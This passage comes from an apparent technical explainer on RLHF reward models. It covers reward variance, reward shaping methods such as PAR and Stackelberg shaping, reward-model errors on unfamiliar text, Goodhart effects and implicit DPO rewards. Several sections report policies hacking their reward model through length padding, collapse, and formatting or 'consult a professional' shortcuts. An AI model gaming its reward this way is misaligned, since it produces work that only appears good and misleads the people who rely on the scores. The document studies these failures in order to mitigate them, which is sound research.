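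$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{1/3}}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the size of the increase, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies to both the ground-truth reward and the reward model's score, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer, and training could take much longer than the minimum.

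Their next theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One has perfect accuracy, but raising the ground-truth reward with it can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly and works quickly. The construction is simple:

- The accurate model puts all the responses in the right order but gives nearly identical scores to those the policy is likely to write.
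- The inaccurate model gives one very good response a much higher score than everything else and orders the remaining responses wrongly.

With 1,000 possible responses, the accuracy of the second model could be as low as 0.2%. How long training with it takes depends mainly on how likely the initial policy is to write that one good response. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training, since at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training.

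The theorem simplifies training by assuming exact gradients with infinitesimally small steps and a "tabular" policy, in which each response has its own adjustable number, so training on one response does not generalise to similar ones. The lower bound on training time also requires exact gradients, but it holds for ordinary language models, not only tabular policies.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose two answers to a question are equally good, one with a worked example and the other with a proof. A reward model that gives a high score only to the worked example will produce varied scores for a policy that often writes one, but nearly constant scores for a policy that writes proofs and almost never gives examples. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train one group of policies quickly and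 another arbitrarily slowly, while a second reward model does the reverse, even when all the policies start with the same average quality.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that trained slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the ground-truth reward. They trained reward models on 80% of the UltraFeedback training set, relabelled with ArmoRM's preferences, and used the remaining prompts for RLHF.

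They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy responses and existing UltraFeedback responses. They built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. After normalising every reward model to the same scale, they ran RLOO three times with each, training the policy for six passes over the data in each run.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
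|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Optimising the squeezed reward model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than optimising less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, optimising one of the trained reward models worked better than optimising the ground truth directly. The theory predicts the direction of these results but not their size. If the constants were equal, the difference between variances of 0.111 and 0.630 would change the minimum training time by a factor of only 1.8.

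The next table shows how well each property predicted the increase in reward after one pass. The values are Pearson correlations.

| Property | Increase in the reward used for training | Increase in ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

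The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The rank correlations published alongside these figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship with accuracy can vary with the choice of reward models. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so those five can't show which matters more. The squeezed model is better evidence because it ranks responses in the same order as the ground truth and differs only in the spread of its scores.

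Accuracy became more important later in training. When policies were trained on the reward models, their ground-truth reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained directly on the ground truth, and it sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained on more accurate reward models tended to reach a given ground-truth reward with less KL divergence. An inaccurate reward model that improves the policy quickly may therefore be the better choice only for a short run.

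A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest ground-truth reward varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward didn't rise correspondingly.

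Multiplying every score by a constant $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, but Razin and colleagues warn against relying on this to fix low variance. When the true gradient is tiny, random variation between sampled responses can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends. Rescaling also weakens the KL penalty, as the formula for the optimum shows. Razin and colleagues instead suggest sampling more responses per prompt to reduce the noise, and training reward models with larger margins.

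The practical implications reportedly also hold for GRPO. The lower bound doesn't apply directly, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores.

### Shrinking differences among the highest scores

Training a policy requires large enough score differences among the responses it currently generates. But large differences among very high scores can do harm, because the reward model was trained on few such responses and the high scores may come from its own errors. Several methods therefore flatten the top of the scale, all by transforming the scores after the reward model has been trained.

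Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by defining a good response as one that would be preferred to some reference response. They want the trained policy to sample from the starting policy's responses, but with each response weighted by its probability of being good. With an adjustable strength, the target is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

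The optimum under a KL penalty has $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the last factor. The two match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good, which under the Bradley-Terry model is

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's score. When the original score is well below the reference, $u$ rises almost one for one with it. Above the reference, $u$ flattens out and never exceeds zero.

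Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. People would barely notice the improvement if the reference is already good, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

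The experiments used PPO on HH-RLHF, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt for helpfulness, and the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried many values of $\beta$ and compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting policy. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance, according to both automated judges. Policies trained on it also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

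The transformation shrinks high scores, which by itself strengthens the KL penalty, and the researchers needed a smaller $\beta$ to reach the same KL divergence. Comparing policies at equal divergence separates the effect of the reward's new shape from that of a stronger penalty. However, one of the judges was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the original's errors.

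Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since an offset that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made the results worse. The curve then starts to flatten at a score of zero, and Bradley-Terry training leaves the position of zero arbitrary for each prompt.

The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while response B has chances of 99% and 45%. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total. Adding the transformed scores multiplies the probabilities, which gives 81% for A and about 45% for B if the two judgements are independent. When a developer adds up several reward models, knowing how each one orders the responses is not enough even for best-of-n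 sampling, because the order of the totals depends on the sizes of the scores. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues chose among up to 191 responses, the transformed sum did better than a weighted sum of raw scores.

### A reward between 0 and 1

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have both, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with $M$ responses from the starting policy:

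$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response would be preferred to one from the starting policy. The table compares the two transformations, using a single reference response for both.

| Score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
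| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

PAR is steepest at zero, where the policy starts, so it preserves score differences among the responses the policy is likely to write early in training and shrinks them as the policy improves. It also flattens differences among very bad responses, whereas the log-sigmoid still rewards improvement there.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to their effect on PPO's value model. This model learns by minimising squared error, so extreme rewards make its training unstable, and the errors then spread to the policy. They prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With their setting of 0.999, that limit is one million, which is too large to be much help. A simpler argument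 gives a tighter limit, because PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a response, and a quantity in that range can't have a variance above 0.25. The KL penalty adds some variance to this.

The main comparison uses Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO for one pass over UltraFeedback prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged its responses against the starting policy's, and the win rates are adjusted for length.

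| Reward used for training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised with a running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

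The policy trained on raw scores collapsed completely, so these results mostly show which methods prevent a collapse. The KL penalty was very weak (a coefficient of 0.005). In a separate test on raw scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. Squeezing scores into a range of 0 to 1 also makes a fixed penalty relatively stronger, so part of PAR's advantage may come from the scale of its rewards rather than the shape of its curve. Simple min-max rescaling did nearly as well. The poor result for the log-sigmoid is hard to compare with the earlier success of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues because they tuned $\beta$ separately for the transformed reward.

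Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with raw scores on HH-RLHF, using four base models. With raw scores, PPO on Gemma2-9B began to hack the reward after about 1,500 steps, and the win rate eventually fell to zero. With PAR, it stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base, both versions improved gradually without collapsing. PAR made less difference under GRPO. This could be because GRPO has no value model to destabilise or because it already rescales the scores, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

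The researchers report that PAR had a limited effect on the best checkpoint from each run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers have more time to stop training safely. In these experiments, they could stop when the reward curve levelled off.

### Designing the reward around the KL penalty

PAR and the log-sigmoid start from a curve with useful properties. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead ask which reward would produce the best policy when the policy is optimised against it under a KL penalty. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. Here the leader chooses the reward, and the follower is the policy given by the formula for the optimum.

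In one example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these responses at 1 and 2, respectively. If the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 1$ and the reward equals the user's values, optimisation raises the neutral response's share to only 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that share to 69% and the average value to 1.69. Exaggerating the preference serves the user better because it counteracts the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its original bias.

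Without a limit, the best strategy would be to exaggerate endlessly, so Wang, Lin and colleagues require every reward to be between 0 and $B$. Let $u(y)$ be the response's value to the user and $\bar u$ the average value under the resulting policy. Raising the reward for $y$ changes that average at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(u(y)-\bar u\big)$$

This is positive for every response better than average and negative for every response worse than average. The best reward is therefore $B$ above a threshold and 0 below it, where the threshold is the resulting policy's average value.

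The optimal reward has only two levels, but the threshold between them depends on how much the responses differ in value as well as on their order. Suppose three responses are equally likely at the start, and $B$ and $\beta$ are both 1. If the user values them at 0, 1 and 10, the threshold is about 6, and only the best response gets the full reward. If the values are 0, 9 and 10, the threshold is about 8, and the best two responses get the full reward. A reward model that gets only the order right can't distinguish these cases.

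The practical version, Stackelberg reward shaping (SRS), estimates the threshold from ten sampled responses per prompt and replaces the sudden jump with a sigmoid curve. The researchers tested it with ARGS and controlled decoding (CD), two methods that steer a fixed model as it generates each token. SHP is a dataset of preferences between Reddit responses. The table shows the average score from the reward model.

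| Test | Base model | Raw scores | Minimum and maximum | Mean and deviation | SRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B, CD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| SHP, Qwen3-8B, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| SHP, Qwen3-8B, CD | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
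| SHP, Llama 3 8B, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

SRS scored highest every time, though often by a small amount. Standardising with the mean and standard deviation did badly, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose $\beta$ to suit the raw scores and then kept it fixed. Standardising changes the scale of the scores, which is equivalent to changing $\beta$, and this baseline had no setting to compensate. Min-max rescaling and SRS both had an adjustable $B$.

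The same reward model guided the responses and scored them in this table, so the researchers also asked GPT-4 to compare responses directly. SRS won or tied 66.8% of comparisons with raw scores on average, so it won more often than it lost only if ties made up less than about a third of them. Wang, Lin and colleagues haven't tested SRS in training and leave its use with GRPO to future work.

For a given prompt, none of these transformations can make a lower-scored response outrank a higher-scored one. If a reward model gives its highest score to a bad response, flattening the top of the scale weakens the incentive to produce that response but doesn't remove it.

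## Why do reward models misjudge unseen responses?

Annotators compare only a tiny sample of the responses that a policy could write, so a reward model has to guess about the rest. It can meet unfamiliar text in three ways:

- Users ask for something that the training prompts don't cover, such as a mathematical proof when annotators compared everyday chat.
- The prompts are familiar, but a different language model writes the responses.
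- The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and training makes it write more of them.

New prompts and new writers cause ordinary distribution shift. The text differs from the training data, but nobody chose it for its score, so the reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. A policy optimised for high scores selects the overrated ones.

### Unfamiliar prompts and writers

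Llama models tend to use fewer, more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models tend to write longer responses, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). A reward model trained on responses in one style may misjudge responses in the other.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. They took an open reward model and English summaries like those in its training data, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

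| Prompts | Responses | Pairwise accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it made the model's confidence less reliable. The 65.69% figure comes from the translated responses, although the survey by Liu and colleagues attributes it to random word changes.

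In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. On slightly damaged responses, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. On badly scrambled responses, its confidence had fallen to match, and it was better calibrated than on the original text, although it is unclear which of two scrambled summaries should win. A reward model may therefore be most misleading on responses that still resemble its training data, which are the ones a policy produces first as it moves away from its starting point.

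Even random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. The reward model seems to have scored the summaries largely without using the text they were supposed to summarise. These results come from one older reward model and one task, so the drops in accuracy may be larger or smaller for current models.

The team also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}\big)$$

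This number is high when both scores are low, which the method treats as a sign of unfamiliar text. On a scale where guessing gets 50% and perfect detection gets 100%, the method scored 73% for translated responses and 63% for translated prompts. It is poorly suited to catching reward hacking, because a response that the reward model overrates has a high score and so looks familiar. The arbitrary offset for each prompt also shifts the result.

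Reward models can also become less accurate when the subject changes. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues with a reward model that scores individual steps of mathematical reasoning. The model did fairly well on physics and chemistry but much worse on psychology and history. Reward models can still help with unfamiliar questions. The survey also reports that reward models trained on easier mathematics improved results on harder problems by 8–10% over a simple majority vote among the answers.

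### Same meaning, different score

Reward models make some errors even when the subject and quality of the responses stay the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the RewardBench test pairs in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. They paraphrased text, added typos, put spaces around punctuation and wrapped prompts and responses in quotation marks. A typo makes a response slightly worse, but they added typos to both responses, so the order shouldn't change.

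The table shows the results for a reward model that they trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alterations | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

They also tested ten of the best models on RewardBench, seven that output a score directly and three generative ones. Both kinds were brittle, and some alterations reduced accuracy to below 50%. Several of the hardest tests were designed to mislead the models, such as one that added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one.

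In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every preferred solution had its final answer in a box and every rejected solution had it under a heading, so a reward model could pick the preferred solution from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The original figure therefore overstates how well the reward model judges mathematics. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, since the format now points to the wrong solution.

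Automatic paraphrasing could change a response's meaning and make the original label wrong. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) checked 40 paraphrases by GPT-4.1 and found that 39 kept the meaning. The exception came from a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country. At that rate, about one pair in twenty would contain a faulty paraphrase. Wu and colleagues used a different paraphrasing model, but if its error rate was similar, faulty paraphrases could explain part of a 5-point drop and a much smaller share of the 12-point drop on safety.

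If several wordings of an answer are equally good but the reward model scores them differently, best-of-n sampling picks the one with the highest score. Policy training then makes that wording more common.

### Why the highest scores are the most inflated

Suppose a response's score $S$ is its true quality $Q$ plus an error $E$. Measure all three relative to their averages for a prompt, and assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. To find the expected quality of a response with a given score, look for a number $k$ that makes $Q-kS$ uncorrelated with $S$:

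$$\text{Cov}(Q-kS,\,S) = \text{var}(Q) - k\,\big(\text{var}(Q)+\text{var}(E)\big) = 0$$

Uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are also independent, so knowing the score tells us nothing about $Q-kS$, whose average is zero. The expected quality is therefore $kS$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\text{var}(Q)}{\text{var}(Q)+\text{var}(E)}$$

If quality and error contribute equal variance to a reward model's scores, then on average half of the amount by which a response scores above the mean is error. A response that scores 4 points above the mean is expected to be only 2 points better than the mean. This reward model would have a pairwise accuracy of 75% on randomly drawn responses, which is in the range that many reward models reach on human preferences. At 90% accuracy, about a tenth of the amount above the mean would be error.

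If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the highest score among 16 responses will average about 2.5, with 1.25 points coming from quality and 1.25 from error. Choosing the response with the highest true quality would give an average quality of 1.77.

The highest-scoring response tends to be overrated even if the reward model has seen many similar responses and its errors average zero. An evaluation on randomly chosen responses would find no overall bias, because the bias appears only among the responses that score highest. Drawing more samples to choose from also increases the average error of the chosen response, whereas it doesn't worsen ordinary distribution shift.

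Training a policy adds a feedback loop. Tang, Chen and He (2026) explain in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that as the policy changes, it can shift towards responses on which the reward model is less reliable, and further optimisation then amplifies the errors there. The reward model's training data doesn't change with the policy unless developers collect more.

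### When more optimisation makes responses worse

The same assumptions predict how quality changes under a KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{S/\beta}$, up to a constant. For normal variables, this raises average quality by $\text{var}(Q)/\beta$ and average error by $\text{var}(E)/\beta$. The KL divergence from the starting policy is $(\text{var}(Q)+\text{var}(E))/(2\beta^2)$, so

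$$\text{gain in quality} = \frac{\text{var}(Q)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(Q)+\text{var}(E)}}\,\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

With both variances at 1, a divergence of 1 nat raises the score by 2 and quality by 1. At 9 nats, the score rises by 6 and quality by 3. The gap between score and quality keeps growing, but quality never falls.

Measuring this gap requires an independent judgement of every response, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a stand-in for human judgement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). By Tang and colleagues' account, Gao's team optimised a policy against one reward model, scored its responses with a stronger one, and measured how the gap grew. This makes large experiments affordable, but it can't reveal errors that both reward models share.

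However, some of the policies that Razin, Fu and their colleagues trained got worse as training went on. Independent normal errors can't produce this decline.

Quality can stop improving if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In the next table, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the middle column. In the last column, one error in a hundred comes instead from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10.

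| Score above average | Expected quality, ordinary errors | Expected quality, occasional large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 |

The occasional large errors hardly matter for scores up to about 4. A score of 6 is so unlikely to come from good quality and ordinary error that a large error is the better explanation, and the response is probably close to average in quality. Choosing responses that score 6 would therefore give worse results than choosing those that score 4. If the errors are truly heavy-tailed and quality has much thinner tails, the expected quality of the highest-scoring responses falls back to average.

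Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call the problem *Catastrophic Goodhart* in the title of a 2024 paper, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent it. Suppose the starting policy's chance of writing a response with an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and compare two ways of changing the policy:

| Error of the responses it learns to write | How often the starting policy writes them | How often the new policy writes them | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
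|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | At least 10 | 0.08 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | At least 1,000 | 0.02 nats |

The second policy has a far higher average score and a smaller divergence, though 99.9% of its responses are no better than before. Continuing the pattern raises the average score without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Such policies therefore exist, but training would still have to find responses that the starting policy almost never produces. Rewards with a fixed ceiling, such as PAR's, prevent this particular failure because no response can have an enormous score.

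Heavy-tailed errors alone can't explain why a policy would end up worse than it started. If errors are independent of quality, selecting responses with large errors gives average quality. Quality falls below average only if the largest errors occur on bad responses, as when a reward model gives high scores to padding or repeated tokens, or if training breaks down for another reason, such as an unstable value model in PPO.

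### Collapse and length hacking in Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how these problems appeared during the training of Nvidia's 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models. Training began with RLHF, followed by reinforcement learning with automatic checks for instructions, mathematics and code.

One team observed in practice that RLHF often became unstable or collapsed when prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, so it drew its RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference dataset. The team doesn't report how many runs failed or compare matched runs with and without the unfamiliar prompts.

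They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming. In early experiments, results on AIME25, a set of competition problems from 2025, fell by 2% when the mathematics prompts were kept. The reward model's data included science and code questions, so some of these prompts may have been similar in style to that data, but the model's scores were still less reliable than automatic checks of the answers.

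To test the effect of size, Wang, Lee and colleagues trained reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same preferences and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The smaller reward models' scores depended more on style and less on overall quality. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its scores by writing longer responses, and its Arena-Hard result dropped substantially after adjusting for style. The policy trained with the largest had a much more stable response length and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25. These two reward models were only about three points apart on RewardBench, at 92.0 and 95.2.

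Liu and colleagues also describe policies that add correct but unnecessary steps to mathematical solutions without getting more answers right.

Changing the algorithm allowed longer training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model. All three versions below have a small KL penalty. Averaging the loss within each response first prevents long responses from carrying extra weight. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before it collapsed.

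| Training method | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Average within each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Bounding the rewards allowed another 400 steps of training and raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score, but the style-adjusted score fell slightly and the AIME25 score fell by two points. Some of the improvement from longer training may therefore come from style, although the differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

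With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without the KL penalty or the other changes, and the results were about as good as with them. That comparison used a different policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reward model size. The experiment that varied only the reward model is stronger evidence that larger reward models are more robust.

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar text can also help training. The reward model had not been trained on unfinished reasoning, and it usually gave low scores to responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer. This discouraged the policy from rambling. But the reward model could just as easily have overrated these responses, and the policy would then have learned to produce more of them.

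### What the 2026 generalisation bounds add

Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's score minus the true reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $w(x,y)$ be how much more likely a prompt and response are under the new policy than in the reward model's training data. The average error on the new policy's responses is then the average of $w \cdot e$ over the training distribution. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

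$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution. The factor before it, the coverage coefficient, measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. It equals 1 if the two distributions match and rises quickly when the policy often writes responses that were rare in the training data.

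Tang and colleagues also show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for new prompts and one for new responses. Modest changes in both can therefore loosen the guarantee more than either change would alone.

For example, the coverage coefficient for best-of-n sampling is $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$ if the training responses come from the same policy and no two scores are equal. The table assumes a typical error of 0.1.

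| Responses drawn | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 11.3 | 1.13 |

By 256 responses, the limit exceeds the whole range of the reward, so it no longer rules out any error. The limit is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the average error for the best of 16 responses would be at most about 0.18.

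The full bound adds one term for evaluating the policy on a limited sample and another for clipping extreme values in the KL penalty. Testing more prompts or drawing more responses shrinks the sampling term but does not reduce the reward model's error. To reduce that error, developers need a more accurate reward model or preference data closer to the policy's current responses.

The bound assumes that every response the policy can write had some chance of appearing in the reward model's training data, and that the coverage coefficient is finite. It also depends on the squared difference between the score and the true reward. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference usually can't be determined from preference pairs, and the arbitrary offset for each prompt would also count as error. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what causes the error than for certifying a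 particular model.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a more reassuring result about new prompts. If developers train a policy on $n$ prompts, the gap between it and the best possible policy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that, as $n$ grows, the training prompts cover nearly all the relevant combinations of those features. They checked the predicted rate in simulations with up to 32 features. The proof also assumes that the policy trains on the true reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover responses that a learned reward model overrates.

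## Which architectures generalise better?

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can score an unseen response differently because they compute the score in different ways. The main designs all start from a language model but use different parts of it.

| Design | How it computes a score | What it keeps of the language model | What it shows about preference strength | Cost per score |
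|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | A linear layer turns the final hidden state into a number | Everything except the output layer, which predicts the next token | A continuous score | One pass over the prompt and response |
| Implicit reward | It compares the response's probability under the trained model and under a frozen reference model | Everything, so it can still write responses | A continuous score | One pass through each model |
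| Generative | It writes a judgement that ends in a choice or a rating | Everything, including the ability to reason in text | A choice or a coarse rating | One pass, plus a step for every token of the judgement |

A generative reward model uses less compute if it scores responses without a written judgement. Developers ask the model whether the response is good and use its probability of answering "Yes" as the score.

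### The implicit reward in DPO

Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward for which a given policy $\pi$ is optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. Any language model $\pi$, together with a reference model, therefore defines a reward through the first term alone. DPO puts that term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains $\pi$ on preference pairs. Developers usually want $\pi$ as their policy, but they can also use it to score responses that other models wrote.

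Implicit reward models tend to rank unseen responses less accurately than models with a scalar head. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counts against one proposed explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit model has to learn both, and writing is often harder. The proof multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every correct response then scores exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct response has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, a model that used to answer correctly once in a million attempts reaches perfect pairwise accuracy while still answering correctly fewer than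 three times in a million.

The researchers tested this on a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, although finding one is hard. The implicit reward model never wrote a valid route itself, but it picked the valid one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar head.

### How one update affects other responses

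Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on the exact tokens in a response. To see why, suppose the hidden states stay fixed and training adjusts only the final layer. With a scalar head, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response $y$ by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\; h(y)\cdot\big(h(y_c)-h(y_r)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the final hidden state. The score rises if the hidden state of $y$ lies closer in direction to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Hidden states capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase can benefit even if it shares no words with the preferred response.

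An implicit reward model uses the output layer, which has separate weights for each token. Suppose we train on pairs where "Yes" beats "No", then test whether "Sure" beats "Nope". The loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so training changes only the weights for those two tokens. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" relative to each other don't change, so their scores stay equal and accuracy on them remains at 50% however long training lasts. The paper proves this for any unseen one-token responses, and shows that a scalar head can rank the same responses correctly if the hidden states separate good ones from bad ones.

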